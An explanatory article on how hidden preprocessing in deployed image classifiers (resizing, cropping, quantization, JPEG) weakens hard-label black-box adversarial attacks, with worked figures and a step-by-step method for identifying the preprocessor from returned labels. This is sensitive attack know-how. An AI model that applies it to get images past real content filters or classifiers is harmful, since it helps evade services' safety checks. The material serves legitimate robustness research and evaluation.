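# Identifying hidden preprocessing in deployed image models from their answers, and what it does for black-box attacks

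## What happens to an image before the model sees it

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns the name of a category, such as "school bus" or "adult content". In a deployed service, the network rarely receives the picture as the user sent it. Other software first decodes the file, shrinks the image, trims its edges and sometimes compresses it again. Engineers call this stage preprocessing. An outsider who sees only the returned category cannot observe preprocessing directly.

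Someone testing a classifier from outside usually sends it thousands of slightly different versions of one picture and checks whether the answer changes. If preprocessing erases the differences, the tester learns nothing from those queries. In *Preprocessors Matter!* (2023), Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini found that a single preprocessing step can make such tests up to seven times less effective, and that a few hundred queries are often enough to identify the step.

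### One photograph, from upload to label

A user uploads a square color photograph, 1024 pixels on a side, as a PNG or JPEG file. The server decodes the file into a grid of 3,145,728 numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Common image formats store each number in 8 bits, so it is a whole number from 0 to 255.

Most classifiers were trained on square images of one fixed size, so the server has to convert the photograph to that size. For ResNet-18, a small, widely studied network with 18 layers, the documentation of PyTorch, a neural network software library, lists these steps: resize the image to 256 by 256 pixels, crop the central 224 by 224, rescale the values to between 0 and 1, then normalize them. The network receives 150,528 numbers, under 5 percent of what the server decoded. It computes a score for each of 1,000 categories, and the service reports the highest-scoring one.

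The crop removes 16 pixels from each side of the 256 by 256 version, or about 64 pixels on the original photograph. Close to a quarter of the picture's area therefore has no effect on the answer.

Knowing the type of network would not reveal any of its preprocessing. The model card for Hugging Face's *resnet18.a1_in1k*, another ResNet-18, lists training images of 224 by 224 pixels and test images of 288 by 288, and the accompanying code loads transforms specific to that model.

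The preprocessor t is a fixed operation that the system applies to an input before passing it to the model f. An outside user interacts with the two together as a pipeline, F(x) = f(t(x)), where x is the uploaded image. The bare model is f without the preprocessor. A query consists of sending one image and reading the answer. A hard label is an answer that gives a single class name, without scores or probabilities.

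### Resizing, cropping, quantization, JPEG

Nearest-neighbor resizing shrinks an image by keeping one pixel from each block and dropping the others, so a reduction from 1024 to 256 pixels a side keeps one pixel in sixteen. Bilinear resizing computes each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby original pixels, and bicubic resizing does the same over a wider neighborhood. Sitawarin and colleagues describe the neighborhoods as 2 by 2 pixels for bilinear and 4 by 4 for bicubic.

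Not all software limits bilinear resizing to a 2 by 2 block of pixels. According to the documentation of Pillow, an image library for Python, its bilinear filter uses all pixels that may contribute to the new value. The difference is large when the reduction is large. When an image is reduced fourfold in each dimension, each new pixel stands for a block of sixteen old ones, but a strict 2 by 2 rule uses only four of them. Two servers that both run "bilinear resizing" can therefore use different pixels from the same photograph.

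Cropping keeps one rectangle of the image, usually the central one, and deletes the rest. Quantization rounds every value to the nearest of a limited number of levels, 256 for 8 bits and 16 for 4 bits. JPEG compression cuts the image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, expresses each as a sum of smooth and fine wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. It generally rounds the fine patterns most coarsely, and a quality setting controls how coarse the rounding is. JPEG can enter the pipeline twice, as the format of the upload and again if the server recompresses the picture before classifying it, but only the server's recompression belongs to t.

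Cropping and resizing are linear operations. If the vector x contains the pixel values of one color channel, then t(x) = Mx, where each row of the matrix M holds the weights that produce one output pixel. For cropping and nearest-neighbor resizing, each row has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Quantization and JPEG involve rounding, so no matrix describes them.

### Invariance and idempotence

A four-pixel image is enough to show the two properties that the rest of this subject depends on. In this example, the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.2 and 0.8 in the top row and 0.4 and 1.0 in the bottom row.

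Let t be the preprocessing applied to a 2×2 image with values 0.2 and 0.8 in the top row and 0.4 and 1.0 in the bottom row. If t is a nearest-neighbor reduction to one pixel that keeps the top left, the output is 0.2 whatever the values of the other three pixels. If t averages the four pixels instead, the output is 0.6, and it stays 0.6 when the top row changes to 0.3 and 0.7, because the two changes cancel. If t quantizes to 4 bits, the levels are one fifteenth apart, and an image with the values 0.21, 0.79, 0.41 and 0.98 produces the same output as the original. In each case t is invariant to some changes in the image, meaning that it turns different inputs into the same processed image, so the model must give them the same label.

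Resizing and cropping together reduce the photograph from 1,048,576 values per color channel to 50,176. Both steps are linear so, ignoring the limits of the pixel range and rounding to whole numbers, each channel has at least 998,400 independent directions in which one can change the photograph without affecting the result.

An operation t is idempotent if t(t(x)) = t(x), meaning that a second application changes nothing. Quantization is the clearest case, since a value already at a quantization level rounds to itself. Cropping or resizing to 224 by 224 pixels likewise leaves a 224 by 224 image unchanged. Sitawarin and colleagues note that most common preprocessing functions are idempotent, but compression by neural networks is not. A tester can use this property to prepare an image that passes through the preprocessor unchanged.

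A chain of idempotent steps is not always idempotent, though. If a user sends the 224 by 224 output of the ResNet-18 recipe back to the same server, the server enlarges it to 256 by 256 and trims the border again, so the model receives only the central part of the first crop.

### Adversarial examples, and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an input that differs slightly from an ordinary one and receives a different label. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes a network that correctly labels a photograph "tiger cat" but labels it "bus" after a slight change to the pixel values. People often cannot see such changes.

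The experiments discussed here measure how slight a change is by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every pixel value. With values scaled from 0 to 1, a distance of 4 on a 224 by 224 color image amounts to about 2.6 of the 255 brightness steps per value if the change spreads evenly. Over the full 1024 by 1024 photograph, the same distance comes to 0.6 of a step per value. An 8-bit file can't record changes smaller than one step, so the change has to be concentrated in some pixels and leave others untouched. Sitawarin and colleagues score an attack by averaging this distance over 1,000 test images. They call the result the adversarial distance, and a smaller one means a stronger attack.

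Changing pixels that preprocessing discards adds to an attack's distance from the original image without affecting the model's answer. Sitawarin and colleagues imagine a classifier that receives one pixel and answers "white" or "black" depending on whether its value is below or above 0.5. Suppose the original image has four pixels, all at 0, and nearest-neighbor resizing keeps only the top left one. Raising that pixel by 0.5 brings the image to the threshold at a Euclidean distance of 0.5. A tester who does not know which pixel is kept may raise all four by 0.5, which doubles the distance to 1.0. If the resizing averages the pixels instead, 1.0 is the smallest distance that reaches the threshold. Knowing the preprocessor therefore lets a tester avoid some of the extra distance it causes, but some is still needed to change the model's input.

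An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack is much harder because the model must give one particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) tested both kinds with 1,000 queries per image against a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, the standard research collection of labeled photographs. The median distance between the original and altered images was 9.75 for untargeted attacks and 71.99 for targeted ones, so results for the two kinds should never be averaged together.

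### Finding one from labels alone

The difficulty of the search depends on what the attacker can observe. An attacker with the network's weights can compute which pixel changes raise the score of a wrong class. An attacker with only the scores can estimate those changes by altering the image slightly and measuring how the scores change. A decision-based attack has only hard labels, and a small change to the image leaves the label the same except near the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images that separates one label from another. The attack therefore has to find an image near that boundary before it can learn anything from small changes.

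Most decision-based attacks share a loop, and HopSkipJump (HSJA for short), the method of Chen and colleagues, is a good one to follow through.

1. Start from an image that already has a wrong label, however different from the original it looks. For an untargeted attack this can be the original buried under random noise; for a targeted attack it is any image of the target class.
2. Find the boundary by binary search. Blend the starting image and the original half and half, query the blend, keep whichever half of the line contains the change of label, and repeat. At the tolerance that Chen and colleagues recommend, this takes about 26 queries on a 224 by 224 image.
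3. Estimate a direction. Add many small random changes to the boundary point, one at a time, and query each result. Changes that keep the label wrong count as +1 and changes that restore the original label as −1.
4. Step in the estimated direction, deeper into the region of wrong labels. If the step is too long and the label reverts, halve it.
5. Return to the boundary by another binary search toward the original, and go around again. Over many rounds the wrong-label image creeps toward the original.

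Step 3 is where the queries go. Written out, the estimate is

v = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b,

where x is the boundary point, the u_b are B random directions of length one, δ is a small step size, and φ is the +1 or −1 read off the label. It works because the boundary looks nearly flat from close by. About half the random changes land on each side, and adding up those on the wrong-label side while subtracting the others leaves, on average, an arrow pointing straight across. The estimator starts with 100 directions per round and uses more as the rounds go on. When Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, counted where the queries of an untargeted HopSkipJump run went, single-query checks of this sort accounted for 93 percent.

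The estimated direction is still inaccurate. *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) calculates the expected cosine similarity between the estimated and true directions, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. With 100 queries on a 224 by 224 color image, the expected value is only about 0.02. It grows with the square root of the number of queries and shrinks with the square root of the number of pixel values. For the full 1024 by 1024 photograph, the same formula gives a value below 0.005. An attacker who searches over the pixels of the upload, when the model receives only a small fraction of that information, therefore gets a much less accurate estimate than necessary.

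Rounding can also erase the small random changes an attack makes to an image. Chen and colleagues set the length of each change, δ, to the current distance from the original divided by the number of pixel values. At a distance of 30 on a 224 by 224 image, δ is about 0.0002, or roughly a ten-thousandth of a brightness step per value. A bare model that accepts floating-point numbers can respond to a change this small, but a server that accepts image files will round nearly all of it away. Debenedetti and colleagues had a similar problem with a commercial image filter. The binary searches in common attacks have tolerances orders of magnitude finer than the smallest difference between two 8-bit images, and many attacks need substantial modification before they work on such a system.

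### Four attacks that the later experiments use

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues started the field in 2017. From an image with the wrong label, it takes a random step that keeps the distance to the original constant, then a small step toward the original, and discards any move that restores the original label. This is a random walk along the boundary with a slight drift toward the original, and it doesn't estimate a direction. The attack needs little tuning but very many queries. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, the original version took more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably.

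*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) searches among directions instead of images. For every direction leading away from the original image, there is some distance at which the label changes, and the attack looks for the direction where that distance is shortest. Measuring the distance takes a binary search, which uses many queries. Sign-OPT avoids most of these searches by making a single query at the old distance in a slightly different direction. If the label is already wrong there, the new direction is better.

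HopSkipJump tests random directions around a point on the boundary, using one query for each. QEBA keeps the same loop but draws the directions from a much smaller set of patterns, for instance by generating noise on a coarse grid and enlarging it smoothly to full size. Li and colleagues argue that useful directions for images also tend to be smooth. They report that this method raises the cosine similarity from about 0.02 to about 0.06 when the smaller set has one sixteenth of the dimensions and captures half the length of the true direction. Their formula gives about 0.04 for those values, so it is safer to assume that searching the smaller space doubles the similarity.

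Debenedetti and colleagues compared three of the four algorithms, all but QEBA, on a 50-layer ResNet with no preprocessor. To reach a median distance of 10 in untargeted attacks, the Boundary Attack needed a median of 4,555 queries, Sign-OPT 2,873 and HopSkipJump 1,752. Without a preprocessor, the choice of algorithm can thus reduce the number of queries by a factor of two or three.

### What the tester may do and know

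A threat model states what an attacker can do, what the attacker knows, and what counts as success. In the one that Sitawarin and colleagues adopted in their 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning paper, the attacker may submit any image and see the label that comes back, but has a limited number of queries per image. The attacker doesn't know the weights, the scores, the training data, the preprocessor or anything else about the system. The system accepts images of any dimensions and crops or resizes them to fit.

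Under these terms, the attacker is told little about the system but can upload files of any size and content. The attacker can therefore design inputs purely to learn something about t. Sitawarin and colleagues do this when they guess a preprocessor and check the guess against the returned labels. A system that takes its own photographs, such as a camera at a gate, would not allow such uploads.

The attacker tries to make the pipeline mislabel as many images as possible with the smallest possible changes, which Sitawarin and colleagues measure on the uploaded image. Most earlier work attacked models without preprocessing, where the model processes the image exactly as uploaded. In their conference slides, Sitawarin and colleagues argue that evaluators should test the whole pipeline instead. An attacker who finds a small adversarial change to the 224 by 224 image must then still find a 1024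 by 1024 image that looks like the original photograph and that the server will shrink to exactly the altered 224 by 224 image.

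## Measuring how much an unknown preprocessor weakens an attack

To measure how much a preprocessor weakens an attack, a tester runs the same attack on the same images against the model alone and against the full pipeline, then compares the adversarial distances. This requires a copy of the model without the preprocessor, which outsiders rarely have, so the measurements come from research on public models.

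Sitawarin and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 on 1,000 ImageNet test images, with up to 5,000 queries per image. They kept the model fixed and changed only the preprocessor. They ran unaware attacks, which treat the pipeline as if it had no preprocessor. For each attack they tried several settings, usually five, and reported the best result. The table gives their results for the strongest untargeted attack, HopSkipJump (HSJA), and the strongest targeted one, QEBA. The "times bare" columns are calculated from their figures.

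| Preprocessor | Untargeted HSJA | Times bare | Targeted QEBA | Times bare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (bare model) | 3.6 | 1.0 | 19.1 | 1.0 |
| Crop, 256 to 224 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 22.2 | 1.2 |
| Nearest resizing, 1024 to 224 | 16.5 | 4.6 | 90.5 | 4.7 |
| Bicubic resizing, 1024 to 224 | 20.6 | 5.7 | 91.2 | 4.8 |
| Bilinear resizing, 1024 to 224 | 25.5 | 7.1 | 90.3 | 4.7 |
| Quantization, 8 bits | 5.0 | 1.4 | 26.5 | 1.4 |
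| Quantization, 6 bits | 7.5 | 2.1 | 39.4 | 2.1 |
| Quantization, 4 bits | 9.7 | 2.7 | 56.4 | 3.0 |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 18.8 | 1.0 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 8.9 | 2.5 | 43.9 | 2.3 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 2.6 | 52.7 | 2.8 |

Resizing from a large upload weakens attacks the most. Sign-OPT, the weakest of the untargeted attacks, needs a distance of 5.7 on a model without preprocessing. HSJA needs almost three times that distance when the model uses nearest-neighbor resizing. JPEG at quality 100 has no measurable effect, and 8-bit quantization increases the distance needed by about 40 percent.

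### Two readings of "seven times"

Sitawarin and colleagues illustrate their headline sevenfold figure with an attack that needs a distance of 3.7 on the classifier alone but 28.5 when the system resizes or compresses images first. The 28.5 is not in the table above. It comes from their appendix, where it is the result for HSJA at its default settings against nearest resizing from 1024 to 224 pixels. The best settings reduce the distance to 16.5, which is 4.6 times the 3.6 needed on the classifier alone.

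The default settings suit the bare model well, so comparing 3.7 with 28.5 fairly describes what happens when someone downloads the attack and runs it. But the comparison is a poor estimate of how much nearest resizing itself weakens the attack, because a factor of 1.7 comes from settings that no longer fit.

The "seven times" figure still holds, but for a different preprocessor. Against bilinear resizing, HSJA needs a distance of 25.5 even at its best settings, which is 7.1 times the distance it needs against the bare model. Anyone who quotes the figure should therefore specify the resizing method and settings.

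### Counting the pixels that reach the model

A short calculation accounts for most of the loss from nearest resizing. Suppose an attack changes every value in one color channel of a 1024 by 1024 image by the same amount c, some up and some down. The Euclidean size of the change is the square root of 1024² · c², or 1024c. Nearest resizing passes on only 224 by 224 of those values, so the model receives a change of size 224c. If the model needs a change of size d before its label flips, the upload needs

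d · 1024/224 = 4.57 · d.

With d = 3.6, this gives 16.5, exactly the measured distance.

Sitawarin and colleagues make this calculation only for the crop. The ratio 256/224 predicts a loss of 14 percent, and attacks that did not account for the crop lost 8 to 16 percent relative to attacks that did. The predictions for resizing are not reported in their paper but calculated here from its published table. From 512 pixels, the ratio predicts a distance of 8.2 for HSJA, and they measured 8.1. From 256 pixels, it predicts 4.1, and they measured 3.9. The ratio also holds across algorithms, with a measured loss between 4.4 and 4.8 for the seven combinations of attack and goal tested at 1024 pixels.

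An unaware attack plausibly spreads its changes evenly across the image. Untargeted HSJA's starting noise and random test directions cover the whole upload, and its binary searches shrink all the changes in the same proportion. Its estimated directions are far too noisy to identify the roughly 20 of every 21 pixels that have no effect, so it can't remove the changes to those pixels. The agreement is only indirect evidence, though, because a total of 16.5 doesn't show where in the image the changes lie.

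Bilinear resizing costs more because averaging cancels part of the change. Take an output pixel that lies a fraction a of the way from one original pixel to the next. Along that axis, the two originals have weights 1 − a and a. If the attack has moved them by independent random amounts of typical size c, their weighted average moves by about

c · √((1 − a)² + a²).

Averaged over all positions, the quantity under the root is 2/3. Over two axes it is 4/9, whose square root is 2/3, so about two thirds of the change's size remains. The expected loss is then 4.57 × 1.5, or 6.9, compared with a measured 7.1. At 512 pixels, the same calculation gives 3.4, compared with a measured 3.5. At 256 pixels it gives 1.7, which is higher than the measured 1.4, probably because nearly every uploaded pixel matters at that size and the attack can find changes that work together. Some of the weakening from averaging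 is unavoidable, because even an attack designed with knowledge of the bilinear resizing from 1024 pixels needs a distance of 6.0.

QEBA seems to avoid the cancellation. It loses a factor of 4.7 or 4.8 under all three resizing methods, close to what the pixel ratio alone would give. Its smooth patterns change neighboring pixels in the same direction, so their average changes too. Targeted HSJA is in between, losing a factor of 5.9 under bilinear resizing. It starts from a photograph of another class, and the difference between two photographs is much smoother than random noise.

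The pixel ratio can also be used to roughly predict the attack's distance when a system chains several steps. Sitawarin and colleagues ran targeted QEBA against a pipeline that resizes from 1024 to 256 pixels, crops to 224 and quantizes to 8 bits. Multiplying the 8-bit result in the table (26.5) by 4.57 gives a predicted distance of 121, and they measured 122.4. For resizing from 512 to 224 pixels followed by 6-bit quantization, the prediction is 90 and the measurement 89.8. The prediction is too low when JPEG at quality 60 replaces the 8-bit quantization in the longer chain. It gives 241, but the measured distance is 283.1, almost 15 times QEBA's distance on the bare model. The "up to seven times" figure is for one preprocessor at a time, and a real service usually has several.

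### Retune the step sizes before blaming the preprocessor

Against 8-bit quantization, HSJA at its default settings needs a distance of 29.1, eight times what it needs against the model without preprocessing. With the best settings, it needs 5.0. Nearly all of the apparent protection comes from a badly chosen step size, so a tester who ran only the default settings would mistake quantization for a strong defense.

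When rounding erases most of HSJA's tiny test changes, the model keeps returning the same label and the estimated direction is useless. Larger changes survive the rounding. Sitawarin and colleagues tuned one HSJA parameter, the update step size γ, which defaults to 10. Against 4-bit quantization, the distance fell from 29.8 at γ = 100 to 22.7, 11.2 and 9.7 with each tenfold increase in γ. Raising γ further can make the attack worse. Against nearest resizing, the best distance was 16.5 at γ = 100,000, and it rose to 26.2 at γ = 1,000,000.

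Default HSJA needs distances of 29.1, 30.4 and 32.3 for 8-bit, 6-bit and 4-bit quantization, and 29.6 and 29.2 for JPEG at qualities 80 and 60. These distances are similar even though the operations differ greatly in how much they remove from an image, so the attack has probably stalled because of a problem in the attack itself.

Poor settings can also change the ranking of attacks. With nearest resizing and default settings, Sign-OPT has the smallest distance at 24.8, ahead of HSJA at 28.5 and the Boundary Attack at 45.4. After tuning, HSJA leads at 16.5, followed by the Boundary Attack at 21.2, while Sign-OPT stays at 24.8. Sign-OPT's distance varies only from 24.8 to 25.4 across all the settings tested, so a tester without queries to spare for tuning might reasonably start with it.

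Sitawarin and colleagues found no settings that work well for every preprocessor, but they offer two rules of thumb. For HSJA, a γ of 1,000 to 10,000 is almost always better than the default. For QEBA, the noise grid should be 32 by 32 for uploads of 256, 512 and 1024 pixels, which is one eighth, one sixteenth and one thirty-second of the image's side. With nearest-neighbor resizing from 1024 pixels, this change alone took QEBA from 138.7, with no coarse grid, to 90.5.

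Tuning also takes queries, but the budget of 5,000 per image covers only the run with the best settings. An attacker who tried five settings on every image would use 25,000 queries per image. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest tuning on a few images first, but they did not look for the way that takes the fewest queries. Their tuned figures therefore make the unaware attack look stronger than it would be in practice, where the loss probably lies between the default and tuned results.

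In the tuned results, JPEG at quality 100 does not increase HSJA's distance, while 8-bit quantization increases it by 40 percent. This is puzzling because an ordinary JPEG decoder also returns 8-bit values and should increase the distance at least as much. Sitawarin and colleagues used a differentiable version of JPEG, which may leave out the final rounding. A server's real JPEG step may therefore still weaken the attack at quality 100.

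### More queries do not close the gap

Sitawarin and colleagues tested whether sending more queries makes up for those wasted when the attacker doesn't know the preprocessor. They ran targeted QEBA with budgets from 500 to 50,000 queries per image, against nearest resizing from 1024 pixels and JPEG at quality 60. The distance stopped falling after about 10,000 queries. Even at 50,000, it was still larger without knowledge of the preprocessor than with it.

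With nearest-neighbor resizing, the unaware attack's distance was about 4.5 to 4.8 times the informed attack's at every query budget. The pixel ratio of 4.57 falls inside that range, which suggests that QEBA never stops changing the pixels that resizing discards. With JPEG, the unaware attack's distance was 1.1 times the informed attack's at 500 queries and 2.5 times beyond 10,000. Early in a search, any attack is still making large, crude changes that survive compression. The preprocessor starts to matter when the attack refines them.

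QEBA may be a special case, though. Its smooth patterns change a kept pixel and its discarded neighbors together, so with a coarse grid it cannot confine a change to the kept pixels, however many queries it makes. HSJA changes each pixel independently and could in principle learn which pixels are kept. The published curves cover only QEBA, so HSJA might still slowly close the gap with a very large number of queries. But at 1024 pixels per side, it has about three million values to test and gets only one yes-or-no answer per query, and few services would allow that many queries.

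Sitawarin and colleagues repeated the test with targeted QEBA on two networks other than ResNet-18, and the result held. On EfficientNetV2-Tiny, behind nearest resizing from 1024 to 288 pixels, the unaware attack needed a distance of 134.2, about four times that of their informed attack. On DEIT3-Small, behind JPEG at quality 60, it needed 95.9, about twice the informed attack's distance. They gave no bare-model distances for these two networks, so the loss as the table defines it is unknown.

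### Compression and resizing in other experiments

Other researchers usually measure the effect by creating adversarial images on a system without the preprocessor, then preprocessing them and counting how many still work. The attack gets no feedback from the pipeline, so it can't compensate with a larger change, and the preprocessor's effect appears as a lower success rate instead of a greater distance. The two kinds of figures can't be converted into each other.

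In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) measured how much JPEG compression weakens four black-box attacks. These attacks use the model's confidence scores, which makes the attacker's task easier than if only hard labels were available. Each attack had to alter 150 photographs of cats so that a ResNet152V2 labelled them "dog". The team then compressed the altered images and counted an image as surviving if it lost less than 0.05 of its confidence.

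The survival rate was 2.00 percent (three of 150 images) for SimBA, which changes the image in small fixed steps, and 1.33 percent (two images) for SimBA-DCT, which makes its steps in wave patterns. It was 15.33 percent for the Square Attack, which overlays colored squares, and 18.67 percent for ECLIPSE, the group's own attack. In their conclusion, Panebianco and colleagues say ECLIPSE succeeded in 89 percent of cases after compression, but they count every image that lost less than 0.3 of confidence as a success. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the score for "dog" passes 0.5, so an image can lose much less than 0.3 and still fall back below 0.5. The strict survival rate can undercount successes, since an image that starts well above 0.5 could lose more than 0.05 and still fool the network. Panebianco and colleagues also don't state the JPEG quality, so their rates are hard to compare with the distances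 for qualities 60 to 100.

The most useful result from Panebianco and colleagues is how much ECLIPSE depends on blurring its estimated directions before applying them. Removing the blur cut survival from 18.67 to 0.67 percent. JPEG mostly discards fine detail, so an attack that makes coarse changes keeps more of its effect.

Very coarse changes survive preprocessing even better. *VisualJevBench* (Zeng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) attacked Jev, a commercial model that answers questions about images with structured decisions such as probabilities or bounding boxes. The attacks added misleading text, false annotations and distracting marks, or rotated and distorted the picture, and used the returned probabilities to choose the most effective version. JPEG compression, median filtering, resizing and color quantization stopped only 17.77 to 28.00 percent of the attacks that had succeeded. Median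 filtering, the most effective of the four, also turned 13.89 percent of the model's initially correct bounding boxes into wrong ones. Preprocessing helps much less against a fake caption than against a pixel-level attack.

Subtler changes can also survive compression. The attack in *Disrupting Hierarchical Reasoning* (2025) alters photographs so that models cannot work out where they were taken. Lowering the JPEG quality from 95 to 75 made almost no difference to this protection, and lowering it to 50 made little. However, the comparison starts at 95, so it doesn't measure any protection already lost at that quality.

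Compression strength also matters. In *DRIFT* (2026), an adversarial patch, a printed-looking pattern placed in the scene, disrupts models that control robots. At JPEG quality 75 and above, the patch still succeeded 75 to 100 percent of the time on two of four groups of simulated tasks. At qualities of about 50 to 60 and below, success on three of the groups fell to between 0 and 12 percent. This resembles the ResNet-18 results, where quality 100 did not increase the distance and quality 80 more than doubled it, although the threshold evidently depends on the attack.

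The closest independent test of cropping and resizing comes from face recognition. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, gave the attacker full knowledge of the recognition model but not of the steps before it. They used 3,000 celebrity photographs of 1024 by 1024 pixels, seven face detectors that each crop the face differently, and four resizing methods. When the attacker and the system used the same detector, the attacks succeeded almost every time. When the detectors differed, success fell by as much as 78 percentage points, to 22 percent.

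The resizing method, in contrast, hardly mattered. This is consistent with the results on ResNet-18, because the attackers in the two studies knew different things. Croft and colleagues built a crop and a resize into every attack, so an attacker who guessed "bilinear" when the system used "bicubic" still targeted roughly the right pixels. The unaware attacks on ResNet-18 did not account for any resizing. Together, the two studies suggest that an attacker gains far more from knowing that the picture is greatly reduced, and which part of it the reduction covers, than from knowing the exact interpolation formula.

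These results don't show that a preprocessor makes the model itself harder to fool. *DRIFT* also tests a patch that the attacker optimized with the compression included. At JPEG quality 50, this raised the success rate from 2 to 28.7 percent, still well below the rate without compression. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026), the attacker changes the image after compression instead of before. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small labeled pictures, a one-step attack that uses the network's gradients cut a ResNet-18's accuracy to 23.4 percent on ordinary images and to 8.5 percent on compressed ones. Compression therefore made that network easier to attack when the attacker's changes didn't have to pass through it.

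## Identifying the preprocessor from class labels

A tester has to find out what the server does to an image, using only the returned labels, to avoid wasting changes on pixels that never reach the model. Sitawarin and colleagues do this by guess and check. They start with a finite list of candidate preprocessors, such as "bilinear resizing to 224 by 224 pixels". For each candidate, they prepare images whose labels must stay the same if the candidate is right and will probably change if it is wrong. Then they submit the images and compare the labels.

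A finite list of candidates is realistic because most systems use the same few image libraries. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) note in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* that scaling steps, unlike a neural network's parameters, have a limited number of possible configurations. The tester can also run every candidate on their own computer, so only the final check uses queries.

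An ordinary photograph makes a poor test image because most small changes leave its label the same, whether or not they get past the preprocessor. An unchanged label is therefore only weak evidence that the preprocessor removed the change. The tester needs images so close to the decision boundary that almost any change that reaches the model can flip the label.

### Building an unstable pair

An unstable pair is two almost identical images that have different labels but usually get the same label after a small disturbance. Sitawarin and colleagues build one in four steps.

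1. Take two images with different labels. Two photographs of different things will do, or one photograph and a copy with enough random noise to change its label.
2. Mix them by choosing each pixel value at random from one image or the other, and submit the mixture. The mixture then replaces whichever image has the same label.
3. Repeat until the two images differ in a single pixel value.
4. Submit the average of the two images and again replace the one with the same label. Repeat until the remaining difference is 1/255, the smallest that an 8-bit file can hold.

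Each mixture roughly halves the number of values in which the images differ. A 224 by 224 color image has 150,528 values, so step 3 needs about 17 halvings for an image of that size and about 22 for a 1024 by 1024 image. Step 4 adds at most eight more. Perfect halving would take 25 to 30 queries in total, but Sitawarin and colleagues report about 40, depending on the image size.

The paper describes only mixtures that receive one of the two original labels. But a random mixture of two photographs looks like noise, and a classifier with 1,000 categories may well give it a third label. The tester can then replace the second image with the mixture, because the search only requires that the two images have different labels.

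A single binary search that blends the two photographs would be enough if the server accepted arbitrarily fine pixel values, but with 8-bit files the blending has to stop when every value differs by at most one brightness step. Two 224 by 224 images can then still differ in all 150,528 values, for a Euclidean distance of up to 1.5. HSJA's average distance on the bare ResNet-18 was only 3.6, so such a pair would not be especially close. The two-stage search ends with a pair 1/255, or about 0.004, apart.

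The decision boundary runs between the two finished images. A disturbance much larger than one brightness step in one pixel will usually move both images to the same side of the boundary, which changes one of their labels. Building the pair requires no knowledge of the preprocessor because every step treats the pipeline as a single function from images to labels.

### Changes that a candidate would erase

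For each candidate, the tester needs a pre-image of each image in the pair, meaning a different upload that the candidate turns into exactly the same processed image. Sitawarin and colleagues find pre-images with a simple greedy search. They raise or lower a randomly chosen pixel value by one step and run the candidate on the result. They keep the change if the output stays the same and discard it otherwise, continuing until the accumulated change is large. The search runs entirely on the tester's computer and uses no queries.

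If the candidate is a crop, the search ends up changing only the border. If it is nearest-neighbor resizing, the search changes only the pixels that the resizing would drop. If the candidate averages pixels, the search can change any of them as long as the average rounds to the same whole number. Suppose it averages four pixels, all at 100. Raising one pixel to 101 gives an average of 100.25, which rounds to 100, so the search accepts the change. By raising some pixels and lowering others, it can eventually reach values such as 140, 60, 120 and 80, which also average 100.

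Sitawarin and colleagues found the greedy search sufficient to find pre-images for operations on whole-number pixel values. Finding pre-images can be practically impossible for some functions, such as cryptographic hashes, which, unlike image preprocessors, are designed to prevent it.

The conference poster by Sitawarin and colleagues shows a simpler version of the check, in which the tester applies the candidate preprocessor to an image and uploads the output. If the guess is right and the preprocessor is idempotent, the server's processing doesn't change the uploaded image, so the label must be the same as for the original. They note that a wrong guess will probably, but not certainly, change the label.

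The simpler check yields only one test image per original, so repeated trials require more pairs. It can also reject a correct guess when the preprocessor is not idempotent, as with the ResNet-18 recipe, which would crop the uploaded image a second time. Pre-images from the greedy search avoid this problem because they pass through the preprocessing only once.

### Right guesses, wrong guesses and the number of trials

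Write t* for the server's actual preprocessor and g for the candidate. Let u be one image of the unstable pair and u′ its pre-image, so that g(u′) = g(u). If the guess is right, then g = t*, and

F(u′) = f(t*(u′)) = f(g(u′)) = f(g(u)) = f(t*(u)) = F(u).

If the candidate is correct, u′ must get the same label as u, and the same holds for the other image in the pair. A single changed label therefore rules out the candidate, provided the server processes identical uploads the same way, which a randomized preprocessor would not.

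Unchanged labels are weaker evidence. If the guess is wrong, the changes usually alter what the model receives, but both labels can survive by luck. Suppose a wrong guess changes at least one label with probability p in each independent trial. The probability that it survives n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Sitawarin and colleagues accept a candidate when this probability is at most 0.01. At p = 0.5, the probability is 0.016 after six trials and 0.008 after seven, so seven are enough. At p = 0.1, the tester would need 44 trials.

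The value of p depends on how the tester changes the images. Near a flat stretch of boundary, a random change leaves an image on either side about equally often, so p would be about 0.5 if the tester submitted only one image. If the tester submits both images with separate random changes, each label stays the same about half the time and both stay the same about a quarter of the time, so p is about 0.75 and four trials suffice. If the tester makes the same changes to both images, they almost always land on the same side, so one of the labels changes and p is close to 1. This is possible for crops and nearest-neighbor resizing, because the candidate ignores the same pixels in every image.

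These values assume that the changes substantially alter what the model receives. Larger changes make this more likely, so the greedy search continues well past the first successful pre-image. Sitawarin and colleagues' algorithm also has an optional step that estimates p before setting the number of trials.

The 0.01 threshold applies to a single candidate. A long list needs a stricter threshold because their algorithm returns the first candidate that passes. Suppose 600 wrong candidates come before the right one, and each passes seven trials with probability 0.008. The chance that at least one of them passes is then about 99 percent. Requiring sixteen trials at p = 0.5 lowers that chance to about 1 percent. A tester who stops at the first changed label needs an average of two trials to dismiss a wrong candidate, so working through the whole list takes about 1,200 trials. Raising the limit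 from seven to sixteen adds only about 18 trials to that total.

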